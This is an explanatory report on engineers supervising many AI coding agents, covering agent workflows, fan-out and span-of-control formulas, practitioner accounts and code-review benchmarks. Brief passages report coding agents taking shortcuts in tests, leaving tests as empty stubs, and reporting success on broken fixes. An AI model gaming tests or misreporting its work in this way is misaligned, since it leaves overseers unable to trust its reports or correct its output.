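# How Human Engineers Supervise Many AI Agents in Software Development

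## What does it mean for one engineer to supervise many agents?

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a software task over many steps, using tools to read files, edit them and run programs, and adjusting its work to the results. During 2025 and 2026, some software engineers began to run several agents at once. One agent might write a feature while others review code, look for security flaws or run tests. The engineer writes less code and spends more time on supervision, which means planning the agents' work, instructing and monitoring them, answering their questions, and reviewing and correcting what they produce.

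How much supervision a group of agents needs depends heavily on the steps a change goes through from idea to user. At each step, an agent can take over some of the work, and a person may have to intervene.

### The path of a change

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files with a record of every past edit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting platform GitHub, describes the usual sequence of work. The sequence starts with an issue, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature, which the team discusses and assigns to a developer. The developer opens a branch, a separate line of work where edits don't affect anyone else's, and records progress there in commits. Each commit groups related edits under a short description, and the team can reverse it later.

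When the work looks finished, the developer submits a pull request (or merge request, on some platforms), which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version of the code. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that this gives colleagues a place to comment on specific lines and leaves a history of what changed and why. Each time the developer pushes new commits, continuous integration (CI) builds the program and runs automated tests, and GitHub displays the results next to the proposed change. Another developer reviews the code and may ask for changes before approving it. Many teams require both an approving review from another person and passing CI checks, which Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists among the common conditions for a merge.

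The merge, or check-in, adds the change to the shared codebase. Users get it only when the team publishes a release, a packaged version of the software with a number and a list of changes. If a test fails or a reviewer objects, the change goes back to its author for more commits. When agents are involved, the author, the reviewer, or both may be programs.

### From autocomplete to background agents

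*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model running in a loop, with access to tools, towards a given goal. A surrounding program called the harness sends the task to the model. If the model's reply requests a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs a command, the harness runs it, in some set-ups only after the user gives permission. The harness then adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends the longer record back to the model. For a bug fix, this can mean searching the code, editing a file, compiling it, reading the compiler's errors, editing again and rerunning the tests until they pass. The loop stops when the model reports that the task is finished, but that report may be wrong.

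Earlier tools did much less. GitHub Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code as the developer typed. Demirer and colleagues date it to June 2022 and call it the first widely adopted assistant of its kind. Chat assistants followed, and developers copied code back and forth between the chat window and their files. A few enthusiasts' projects in 2023, such as AutoGPT, were already built to work as agents, but the models weren't capable enough. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that the best model of the time resolved 1.96% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects.

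From early 2025, several products let a developer describe a task and watch an agent carry it out across many files. Demirer and colleagues call these sync agents because the developer follows the work as it happens, approves the edits and remains responsible for adding them to the codebase. An async agent works alone in the background. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, and the agent starts up on a cloud machine, finds the relevant code, makes edits, runs tests and pushes commits to a draft pull request. The developer gets a notification when it finishes and can merge the result or ask for revisions.

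One engineer can supervise many agents only if the agents work in the background. Autocomplete needs someone typing, and an agent that works alongside a developer takes up most of the developer's attention. *The future of agentic coding* (Osmani, 2026) calls an engineer who steers one agent live a "conductor" and one who hands work to several background agents an "orchestrator". The orchestrator's effort goes into writing a good task description and checking the result, which leaves time in between for other agents if nothing goes wrong.

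These categories describe a way of working more than a product. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run in either mode, as Demirer and colleagues point out. Knowing that a team uses Codex therefore tells us very little about how closely anyone watches it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) sets out a scale of six levels based on what the agent may do without permission and what a person must still approve. At the level that fits a background agent, the agent plans, implements, tests and submits changes by itself, and a person approves only the finished outcome.

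### Three ways to arrange many agents

The simplest arrangement is to run agents in parallel on separate tasks. Osmani's example is a feature that needs server code, an interface and new tests. The engineer gives each piece to a different agent and receives three pull requests, which may not fit together. If the server code changed along the way, the agent that wrote the tests may have to revise them, and the engineer has to notice this. Someone also has to understand each agent's work.

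Another option is to put specialist agents at successive steps of the same change. Microsoft's *Meet 4 developers leading the way with AI agents* describes a system like this built by JM Family, an American Toyota distributor. One agent works on requirements, another writes the "user stories" that explain what the business wants, and others write code and documentation. People still did some steps by hand when Microsoft published the account.

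OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team*, a guide for engineering managers, recommends a similar division of work. Agents take the first pass at building, testing and reviewing, while engineers do the final review and merge the code. OpenAI also suggests having the model write tests in a different session from the one in which it wrote the feature. It warns that models sometimes take shortcuts in tests or leave them as empty stubs. A model working in a fresh session is presumably less likely to fit the tests to the code it wrote earlier.

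The remaining arrangement puts a lead agent between the engineer and the other agents. *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (Zehentleitner, 2026) describes a software product built this way. Six agents each took one area, such as the interface or user accounts, and a seventh coordinated them. Even with a lead agent, supervision took 20 to 24 hours of Zehentleitner's time, between a quarter and a third of the 78 hours the project lasted.

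Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses a lead agent only for code review. When an engineer opens a merge request, the lead agent manages up to seven specialist reviewers, which cover subjects such as security, performance and documentation. It removes duplicate findings, judges how serious each one is and posts a single comment, so the engineer doesn't have to read a separate report from each reviewer. But if the lead agent wrongly rates a problem as trivial, it may get no attention.

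Teams mix these arrangements. JM Family's specialists, for instance, work under an "orchestrator" agent. The number of agents is therefore hard to interpret on its own. An engineer with five agents on five tasks has five changes to understand, but only one if the five are specialists working on the same bug.

### A bug in a payments service

In a hypothetical example, a payments service has a bug that charges a customer's card twice if she presses "Pay", loses her connection and presses it again. The engineer responsible writes an issue describing the bug and sets five agents to work.

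1. The writing agent finds the code that handles charges, opens a branch and drafts a fix. Each purchase now carries a unique key, so that the service can recognise a repeated request and return the original result without charging again. The agent submits a pull request.
2. The review agent reads the change for mistakes. It reports that two identical requests arriving within milliseconds of each other could both pass the check before the service has stored the key.
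3. The security agent looks for ways to abuse the change. Could one customer send another customer's key and see the details of that person's payment?
4. The test agent writes a test that submits the same payment twice. It confirms that the test fails on the old code and passes on the new.
5. The check-in agent waits for CI and for any required approval, sorts out conflicts if a colleague has changed the same files in the meantime, and merges.

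The process would be less smooth than the list suggests. The review agent's finding sends the change back to step 1, and the later checks have to run again on the new version. The engineer also has to settle questions that no agent can answer from the files, such as how long the service should remember a key. A day is enough for a dropped connection, but perhaps not for a shop whose systems retry failed payments over a weekend. If the review agent calls the timing problem serious and the writing agent replies that the database already prevents it, someone has to find out which is right. Before any of this starts, the company has to decide which credentials the agents get and whether the check-in agent may merge without a person's approval.

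The engineer supervises five agents, but they all work on one change, and for much of the time only one or two of them are running. An engineer who used the same line-up on ten bugs at once would have 50 agents and ten changes to keep track of.

### How the one-to-many idea arose

On 22 March 2025, in *Revenge of the junior developer*, an essay on the website of the coding-tools company Sourcegraph, Yegge (2025) predicted that developers would be running "agent clusters" by the third quarter of that year, with many agents working in parallel on different tasks. By early 2026 at the latest, he expected "agent fleets", in which one developer would run a hundred or more agents. Supervisor agents would nudge the ones that got stuck and call in the human only for the hard cases. In his sketch of a future organisation chart, an ordinary developer sits where a second-level manager would, with one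 group of agents clearing old bugs, another building features and a third working on a long migration. Yegge himself was running two agents at the time, and he said his dates might need another six months.

The phrase "human-agent ratio" comes from Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), which dealt with office work in general. Microsoft called the ratio a new metric for organisations and asked how many agents a given role or task needs and how many people it takes to guide them. It said that too few agents per person would waste both human and agent capacity, while too many would overwhelm people's ability to judge and decide, leading to business risk and burnout. Microsoft gave no figure for the right balance and said only that it would differ from task to task.

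The same publication introduced the "agent boss", a person who builds agents, delegates to them and manages them. Its survey covered 31,000 knowledge workers in 31 markets in February and March 2025. In it, 36% of leaders and 21% of other employees said managing agents might become part of their work within five years. These are expectations, and Microsoft sells the agents in question. When GitHub's background agent came out in May, Microsoft promoted it as a full member of the team that could take on code reviews, tests and bug fixes.

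Reports of actual practice were more modest. Gergely's *New trend*, an issue of the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter, described engineers who had started to run a few agents at once. Sid Bidasaria, an engineer at Anthropic, was running several during their interview and said they made him more productive. The developer Simon Willison had doubted the practice because he could review only so much code, but then found a growing number of side tasks he could hand off while he concentrated on one significant change. Armin Ronacher, creator of the web framework Flask, had cut back, saying "it's only so much my mind can review!" The only people Gergely had heard of using parallel agents successfully were senior engineers, whose jobs already involved delegating, reviewing and coping with interruptions.

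Jay Parikh, who heads Microsoft's CoreAI group, has given the closest description by an executive of something like the payments line-up. In Runtime's *Microsoft's Jay Parikh*, an interview from Microsoft's Ignite conference in 2025, he said that the company's most advanced engineers give complex work to a "team of agents", use other agents to help verify it, and use still others to help deploy it and fix faults in production. He was describing present practice, but only among the most advanced teams, and he gave no numbers. He did not mention a separate agent for check-in. Microsoft reports that at its Build conference in 2026 he advised moving first-pass code review to agents and keeping people for oversight of the architecture.

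By then coding agents were common. Robbes and colleagues looked for traces of them in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted them by 21 February 2026. The traces show that someone used an agent on a project, but cannot show how many agents that person was running at once.

Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, Amazon Web Services' agent product, estimates in Doerrfeld's *One engineer, 50 agents* (2026) that one engineer there may run up to 50 agents at once. Because these agents plan, implement, review, fix and open pull requests, 50 agents may be working on far fewer than 50 separate changes. The figure is also a maximum rather than a typical day's count, and it comes from a team using its own product.

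Kam's account is more useful on the engineers' daily work. They spend much of their time deciding how to split the work and writing down team conventions, because an agent without them produces something that suits its own task and is "not great for everyone else". They also ship an optional add-on quickly if the team can easily withdraw it, but review a decision about how the product handles memory more slowly and closely, because customers will come to rely on it.

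## How many agents can one engineer supervise?

An engineer who has to understand and check the agents' work seems able to supervise only a few at a time, perhaps two to four. Developers who regularly run agents in parallel mostly report numbers in that range, and a formula from robotics gives similar numbers under plausible assumptions. A few people report running 20 or even 50. Those reports may well be accurate, but they don't show that one person can supervise that many, because agents can run unsupervised.

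### The fan-out formula

By the early 2000s, robots could work unattended for a while, which raised the question of how many one operator could supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out and derived it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to it before leaving it alone again.

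Suppose a coding agent works usefully for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of an engineer's attention. A full round lasts 25 minutes and takes up a fifth of her time, so five such agents would take up all of it. For any pair of times:

number of agents = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains that the ratio is the number of other robots an operator can attend to while one robot works alone, and the 1 is that robot.

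The result is very sensitive to interaction time. If the 5 minutes cover only the agent's questions and its next instructions, and the engineer needs 5 more to review each result, interaction time doubles to 10 minutes. The formula then gives 1 + 20/10, or three agents. Her output falls by a larger proportion, from 12 rounds an hour to 6, because when she has no idle time it depends only on how many minutes she spends on each round.

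For the same reason, a high fan-out doesn't necessarily mean high output. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. If each agent needed 40 minutes for the same task, the fan-out would rise from five to nine, but the engineer would still get through 12 rounds an hour. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that instructions good enough to keep a robot going for longer may take so much effort to write that the operator ends up worse off. Engineers who write long specifications for their agents face the same trade-off.

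### When agents have to wait

The basic formula leaves the operator no slack, and it holds only if every robot gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected for this by adding the time that robots spend waiting:

number of agents = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

Robots wait partly because the operator is busy with another robot and partly because she hasn't noticed that they need her. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in an experiment in which 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. On average, queueing for a busy operator accounted for 35 seconds of waiting, and unnoticed problems accounted for 264 seconds.

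Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. The 36% came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired on their own unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version recommended schedule changes to relieve busy periods. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones and couldn't effectively control all four. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

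If each agent in the coding example sits unnoticed for 5 minutes, the denominator grows from 10 minutes to 15 and the formula gives 2.3, which means two agents. Even without waiting, three agents at 10 minutes each would take up all of the engineer's time, and two would take up 67% of it. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

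Waiting usually does less harm with coding agents than with drones. A neglected drone may fly into a danger zone, whereas a finished coding agent can wait overnight with little harm beyond the delay, though its branch may fall behind colleagues' changes. An engineer can therefore start more agents than the formula allows and let the results pile up.

### Where coding departs from the formula

Crandall and colleagues derived the formula for identical robots that perform independently of each other, but coding agents often differ and depend on each other's work.

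For robots that differ, Crandall and colleagues offer a test instead. Each robot must be able to work alone for as long as the operator needs to attend to all the others. Suppose four agents need 5 minutes of attention each, and a fifth, working on an interface change, gets stuck after 8 minutes alone. Attending to the other four takes 20 minutes, so the fifth sits idle for 12 of them. The team fails the test, even though its average neglect time might be long enough.

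Dependence between tasks is harder to account for in a calculation. A developer interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had run agents on overlapping work in one repository, and reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Some work also doesn't benefit from more agents. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a map with two targets, where a third robot is useless however well the operator can control it. Similarly, a feature whose parts each build on the last leaves little for extra agents to do.

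Switching between agents also takes time. Crandall and colleagues point out that when an operator turns back to a robot, she first has to work out what it has been doing, and its performance may keep falling in the meantime. An engineer may have to recall the task, the approach she agreed to and the reasons for it, then read the changes. Olsen and Goodrich add that interaction effort grows with the number of robots, since the operator has more to keep in memory. If every extra agent added one minute to the original 5 minutes of attention, the engineer could manage three agents instead of the five given by the simple formula.

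How many agents an engineer can supervise also depends on how much she trusts them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can work by itself and how long the person thinks it can. An engineer who checks every 5 minutes on an agent that could work for 20 has a fan-out of two. If she leaves it for 40 minutes and it goes wrong after 20, half of its work is useless. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports the same problem across three experiments. Perkins found that how far a team could scale depended on the match between what the robots could do and how people divided their attention. An engineer who keeps checking as often as before may therefore gain little from more capable agents, though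 frequent checks may be sensible when mistakes are serious.

### A manager who handles only the exceptions

In the fan-out examples, the engineer takes part in every round. She could instead let agents finish the routine work and bring her only what they can't handle. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models firms that work this way. Production workers learn to solve the easiest or most common problems, and specialised problem solvers handle the rarer or harder ones. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to match each problem with someone who knows the answer.

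With agents as the workers and an engineer as the problem solver, this gives a simple formula for her span of control, the number of agents she can serve:

span = 1 / (human time per escalated task × share of tasks escalated)

One unit of time is how long an agent takes to do a task. If that is 20 minutes and the engineer spends 5 minutes on each escalated task, those 5 minutes count as 0.25. When agents escalate one task in five, the span is 1 / (0.25 × 0.2), or 20 agents. Every 20 minutes, the 20 agents work through 20 tasks and escalate four, which takes up all 20 minutes of the engineer's time.

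If the agents escalated everything, the span would be four, close to the fan-out of five for the same times. The fan-out is higher because an agent in that formula stops working while the engineer attends to it, whereas an agent in the span formula keeps working.

The increase to 20 comes entirely from the 16 tasks that the engineer never looks at. Many teams require a person to approve every change, so they wouldn't accept this. If she spends even 3 minutes reviewing each change, on top of 5 minutes for each escalated task, she averages 4 minutes a task and her span falls back to five.

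The formula also works only if agents recognise what they can't handle. An agent that reports success on a broken fix lowers the share of escalated tasks, which makes the span look larger than it is. Better agents may help less than expected, because the easy questions will probably disappear first, leaving the harder ones. If agents escalated only one task in ten, but each of those took 15 minutes to sort out, the span would fall from 20 to about 13.

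Neither formula contains an error rate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The answer will vary with the goal, the field, and how much an organisation values reliability over cost.

### How many agents developers run in practice

Long and colleagues at Microsoft Research interviewed 14 developers and researchers from their own organisation, half of them PhD interns. All had run parallel sessions at least ten times. Eight reported running three sessions at once, the most common set-up, and most worked with two to four. The most sessions each person had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who sent small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions.

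The developers typically started a second or third agent to fill the time while the first was working, but that spare time soon ran out. One developer with five or six agents going was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Another couldn't remember what they had told an agent by the time they got back to its window. All 14 described some burden of coordinating and monitoring. They most often missed agents' questions and errors, so agents sat waiting for answers, much like the overlooked drones.

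In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood infer interaction effort, which is hard to observe directly, from measured fan-out. The same method gives a rough figure here. If three sessions fill a developer's time, each takes a third of it, so an agent that works alone for 20 minutes needs about 10 minutes of attention per round. That happens to match the example with review included. But three may be a comfortable number for these developers, well below their limit.

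Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot to ease the burden. It works out which tasks can run side by side, logs each session, and shows on a dashboard which agents are running, finished or stuck. In the trial, 16 developers from the same company, nearly all fairly new to parallel agents, used ParallelPilot on one small app and worked without it on another. The researchers varied which app was paired with the tool and whether developers used the tool first or second. Each app had six tickets (written tasks), including two that changed the same file and two where one depended on the other. The developers had 20 minutes per app. Without ParallelPilot, they could still open as many GitHub Copilot sessions as they liked.

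With the tool, they completed an average of 5.69 of the six tickets, up from 4.19. Fourteen of the 16 finished all six, up from eight. They completed 63% more tickets per minute, and the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19, and their rating of the effort of keeping track fell from 4.63 to 2.75.

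Participants' sense of control rose only slightly, from 3.94 to 4.31, and the change was not statistically significant. Their ratings of how well they had redirected agents and how much they trusted the output also showed no significant change. With 16 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement, but the interviews suggest another reason for the weak result. Some participants had kept up their understanding by reconstructing each agent's progress themselves, and the dashboard made that unnecessary. One described "giving up my internal representation", and another admitted to "not thinking as hard". Nine of the 16 saw no difference between the set-ups in how easy the output was to verify.

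The trial is good evidence that better tools can cut waiting and switching enough to add about one agent. It is much weaker evidence on how many agents a person can supervise, because nobody had to review code, handle pull requests or merge anything. It therefore left out the review time that cut the fan-out from five to three in the earlier example. Twenty minutes is also too short for people to forget much. On the other hand, the six-ticket limit may have hidden part of the gain, since most people using the tool ran out of work. Some of the benefit may also have come from handing the planning to ParallelPilot's planner, a strong language model, rather than from the dashboard.

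### What takes up the attention

"Interaction time" covers very different activities. The engineer Thomas Sheridan had earlier divided human supervisory control, the work of directing machines such as autopilots and industrial robots, into five stages. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the South Korean university KAIST, examined whether those stages still fit coding agents.

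The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects. The developers thought aloud and afterwards drew diagrams of how they supervised. The researchers derived seven stages from these sessions and diagrams. The last column below relates each stage to the fan-out formula.

| Stage | What the developer does | Sheridan's stage | Place in the fan-out formula |
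|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and success criteria; the written plan is also the agent's first instruction | Plan and the first part of Teach | Interaction time |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning and edits as it works | Monitor | Interaction time, although the agent is working |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None | Neglect time |
| Review | Reads the changes, runs tests, tries out the feature | Part of Monitor | Interaction time |
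| Teach | Prompts the agent again to correct a problem | Intervene and Teach | Interaction time |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the code by hand | Intervene | Interaction time |
| Update Assets | Records lessons in files that agents will read on later tasks | Learn | Interaction time now, less of it later |

A developer is free to supervise other agents only during Wait. Some developers used the time that way, and one would go on to another round of planning and instructing. Another did other work or watched YouTube. Monitoring doesn't fit the formula well because the developer is busy while the agent works. Two people using the same agent on the same task could have very different fan-outs, depending on how much of the run they watch.

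Park and colleagues also studied 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. In the 30 they read first, they tagged 1,114 passages on supervision, of which 366 concerned review, 73 monitoring and 74 waiting. These counts show how often people discussed each activity, not how much time they spent on it. Developers commonly put more effort into the plan so that the agent could work alone for longer and need fewer corrections. Some claimed that agents with a good enough plan could run "for days without interruption". Others had agents check each other's work in a loop and looked only at the final output.

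It is unknown whether the extra planning is worth the effort. Park and colleagues describe what developers do but did not test which habits save time or prevent errors. They also introduced the 19 developers to Sheridan's framework before asking for the diagrams, which may have influenced the stages the developers drew. The framework seems less likely to have led them to separate watching an agent from leaving it alone, since it has no stage for waiting.

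### Agents running and agents supervised

An engineer supervises an agent only if they follow its work well enough to answer its questions, notice when it goes wrong and correct the result. Attention limits how many agents an engineer can supervise, while the number they can run at once depends mainly on computing capacity and budget.

Olsen and Goodrich measure fan-out by giving an operator more robots than she can use, counting at intervals how many are working effectively, and taking the average. Robots that are switched on but stuck don't count. Olsen and Goodrich also describe a slower method, which is to keep adding robots until the team's performance stops improving.

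Reports from heavy users rarely measure anything like this. The developer with 20 cloud sessions used them for small issues that didn't touch each other, which need the least attention. Kathy Kam's maximum of 50 at Amazon's Kiro team is a count of agents, not separate changes. According to Long and colleagues, the coding-tools company Cursor has reported that running agents in parallel can double the number of pull requests a week, and that one engineer with a fleet of agents took on an 18-month migration. These claims come from a company that sells the agents, and they describe output without showing how closely anyone checked the code.

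The investor Tunguz reports in *how many agents can you manage* that his agents' tasks last from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, that he loses track of which agent is doing what, and that he throws away half the work because the agents misread his instructions. Discarding half the results doubles the attention each usable one requires, so ten agents run this way may deliver no more than five that he briefed properly.

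Total agent-hours per day is also a poor measure of supervision. Ten agents running for eight hours produce 80 agent-hours whether the engineer reads all of their results or none. An agent that retries the same failing test all night also adds to the total.

Lead agents like Cloudflare's code reviewer further widen the gap between how many agents an engineer runs and how many they supervise. Perkins found that operators who direct robots in groups, as they need to at large scale, see less of what each robot is doing and have less control over it. Similarly, an engineer who talks only to a lead agent might have 20 agents running but be supervising only the lead.

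Suppose the lead agent keeps the 20 agents supplied with 20-minute tasks for six hours. They would finish 360 changes. If each review takes 10 minutes, an engineer who did nothing else in those six hours could review 36 of them. The other 324 would have to wait or be merged without her review.

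## What can code-review agents do, and what do they miss?

Code-review agents find real bugs, including some that people overlook, and in at least some projects developers act on most of their comments. But in two 2026 benchmarks built from real pull requests, no single agent found more than about a third of the problems. Engineers can benefit from using these agents, but they have little reason to stop reading important changes themselves.

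### What human review is for

The most obvious purpose of code review is to find defects. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds knowledge transfer and shared standards of quality. It also describes review as the point where a second engineer decides whether to ship a change, edit it lightly or reject it.

A colleague who reviews the fix for the double charge in the payments service might notice the timing problem. She might also know that the refunds team already labels its requests with unique keys in another format, and ask the author to use that format so that the company doesn't end up with two systems. Once she has read the change, she can repair it if it breaks while the author is away. Her approval also makes her partly responsible for it.

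*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) points out that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Review therefore kept up, and by reading each other's changes the team learned how the system fitted together, without anyone planning it. Agents now write code far faster than anyone can read it. A review agent can take over some of the search for defects and enforce the team's written conventions. But a company can't hold an agent responsible for an outage, and the team learns nothing from a change that nobody reads. The lost learning matters less to a developer who works alone.

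### From pull request to comment

Most review agents work in roughly the same way. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, and Anthropic, on the help page for its Code Review product, describe the main steps. For the payments fix, they would look like this:

1. Gather the change and its context. When the author opens the pull request, the tool collects the changed lines, the code around them and sometimes a map of which parts of the program depend on which. Here it needs the code that stores the keys as well as the code that checks them.
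2. Generate candidate problems. A language model reads this material and lists what might be wrong. One candidate is the timing problem with two near-simultaneous requests.
3. Check each candidate. The tool looks for evidence that the problem can or can't occur. If the database already refuses a second charge with the same key, the tool drops the candidate.
4. Remove duplicates, such as two descriptions of the same timing problem in different words.
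5. Rank the remaining findings by severity and post them as comments on the lines concerned, often with a summary.

Simpler tools don't filter or rank, so the engineer has to do the sorting.

Anthropic's product runs several agents in parallel, each looking for candidate problems of a different class. Cloudflare's specialist reviewers divide the work in a similar way. Running agents in parallel shortens the wait, and a narrow task probably makes a model less likely to stop after a few obvious findings.

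Extra reviewers seem to help even when they aren't specialists. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. When the same model reviewed a piece twice in separate sessions, the two sets of errors it found overlapped by only 52.2%. But extra reviewers also produce more false alarms and duplicates, so a system with many reviewers depends heavily on the step that checks their findings.

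### What false alarms cost

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer finds problems. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. If a change contains six real problems and an agent posts ten comments, three of which point to real problems, its precision is 30% and its recall is 50%.

The seven false alarms take up the engineer's time. In the earlier fan-out example, each agent worked alone for 20 minutes and then needed 10 minutes of attention, review included, so she could supervise three agents. If she spends even one minute dismissing each false alarm, each agent needs 17 minutes of attention instead of 10. The formula then gives 1 + 20/17, or about two agents.

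A review agent saves an engineer time overall only if it lets her skip some of her own reading, which requires high recall. If it reports half of the real problems, its comments don't show where the other half are, so she has to read the whole change as well as the comments. High precision reduces the time she spends on false reports, but it doesn't let her read less of the change.

Review tools differ widely in how they balance precision, the share of their comments that match a known problem, and recall, the share of known problems they find. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares a new review tool with Claude Code and Codex on a benchmark of known problems in pull requests. With two of the models tested, Claude Code had a precision of only 7% to 8% and a recall of 23% to 29%. Codex had a precision of 28% and a recall of 5%. The new tool had a precision of 25% to 38% and a recall of 12% to 20%.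 If each comment took one minute to check, an engineer would spend more than 12 minutes per known problem at 8% precision and about 3 minutes at 33%.

These figures probably understate precision, because a comment about a real problem that isn't on the list counts as a false alarm. Faulty labels can also distort such results badly. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six current models from different companies judge whether short programs met a written requirement. When the models also had to explain and fix any fault they found, they rejected 20.3% of the programs that the original benchmark marked as correct. After Farrag corrected the labels and removed doubtful cases, they rejected 5.9% of correct programs.

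The models in Farrag's test accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs, so their recall was about 99%. Their precision depends on what share of the programs are buggy. If 30 of 100 programs were buggy, a reviewer with these error rates would flag about 30 buggy programs and 4 correct ones, for a precision of 88%. If 10 were buggy, it would flag about 10 buggy programs and 5 correct ones, and precision would fall to 65%. If two were buggy, precision would be about 26%. As coding agents write fewer bugs, a larger share of an unchanged reviewer's reports will be false alarms.

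### How many problems do the agents find?

Real pull requests are harder to review than short programs, because the written requirement is often incomplete and a fault may depend on code elsewhere in the repository. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced reported bugs in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that had introduced them, then gave those pull requests to review agents. They tested four models in two set-ups, first with a single pass and then with the model criticising and revising its own review. They also tested Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist.

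In Pereira and colleagues' test on 174 pull requests, the two best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each found about 33% of the known bugs, and 46% and 49% of the most serious ones. Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs, even though the language models used as judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged the tool by how sensible its comments looked would not have known how many bugs the tool had missed.

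All of these bugs had already entered the shared codebase, so anyone who reviewed the changes had missed them. Catching a third of such bugs would be valuable. It is unclear how well the result applies to other code, since the pull requests come from just 11 projects. The public bug reports may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores, but stronger models have been released since.

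Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite case, using problems that human reviewers had caught. They turned 234 review comments from 184 pull requests into automated tests that failed on the original change and passed once the author had dealt with the comment. They then gave each tool's comments to a coding agent, let it revise the change, and ran the tests.

| Review tool | Comments per pull request | Share of all 234 tests passed | Share of the 42 tests that run the code |
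|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% |

Together, the four tools passed 41.5% of the tests. Some of the failures reflect strict marking, because most tests inspect the text of the code without running it. In one case, a human reviewer wanted the length limit on a database field removed. Claude Code flagged that the limit could cause trouble but suggested raising it, and this counted as a miss.

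The tools did best on bugs and unusual inputs, which a reader can often spot in the changed lines. They did poorly on documentation and design, and passed only 8% to 27% of the tests on maintainability (how easy the code will be to read and change later). In one case, a human reviewer had asked the code's author to detect Google's Colab service the way the rest of the project did. An agent that looks mainly at the change would probably miss this convention. Zhang and colleagues suggest writing such conventions into files that agents read, as the Kiro team at Amazon already does.

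Still, when Zhang and colleagues checked 92 of the tools' comments by hand, they judged 77 useful. The sample covered only six pull requests, but it suggests that agents often raise valid points that human reviewers don't.

### Review agents in daily use

Review agents are now common. Osmani cites GitHub's figures that Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews and that more than one in five reviews on the platform involve an agent. Companies that use review agents report good results, but they mostly measure how people respond to the agents' comments, which can't show how many bugs the agents missed.

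Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company uses its own code-review agents on nearly every pull request. The share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The agents reported findings on 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each, and on 31% of changes under 50 lines. In one case they flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication in a live service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone. The agents don't approve changes, and a review takes about 20 minutes on average.

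Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Engineers probably don't mark every wrong finding, so the true error rate is probably higher. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects. Developers left 15,652 comments unresolved, and only 1,056 of those received a reply. Most developers who disagree with an agent's comment, or don't have time for it, seem to ignore it without replying.

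Even so, developers in those projects accepted about 71% of the comments, marking them as resolved or saying they had fixed the problem. When they explained why they hadn't acted on a comment, they most often said that the suggestion was wrong or that the code was that way on purpose. They were most likely to accept comments that included a ready-made code change, and less likely to accept long ones. The acceptance rate varies a lot between settings, though. Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers left 60% to 70% of such comments unresolved.

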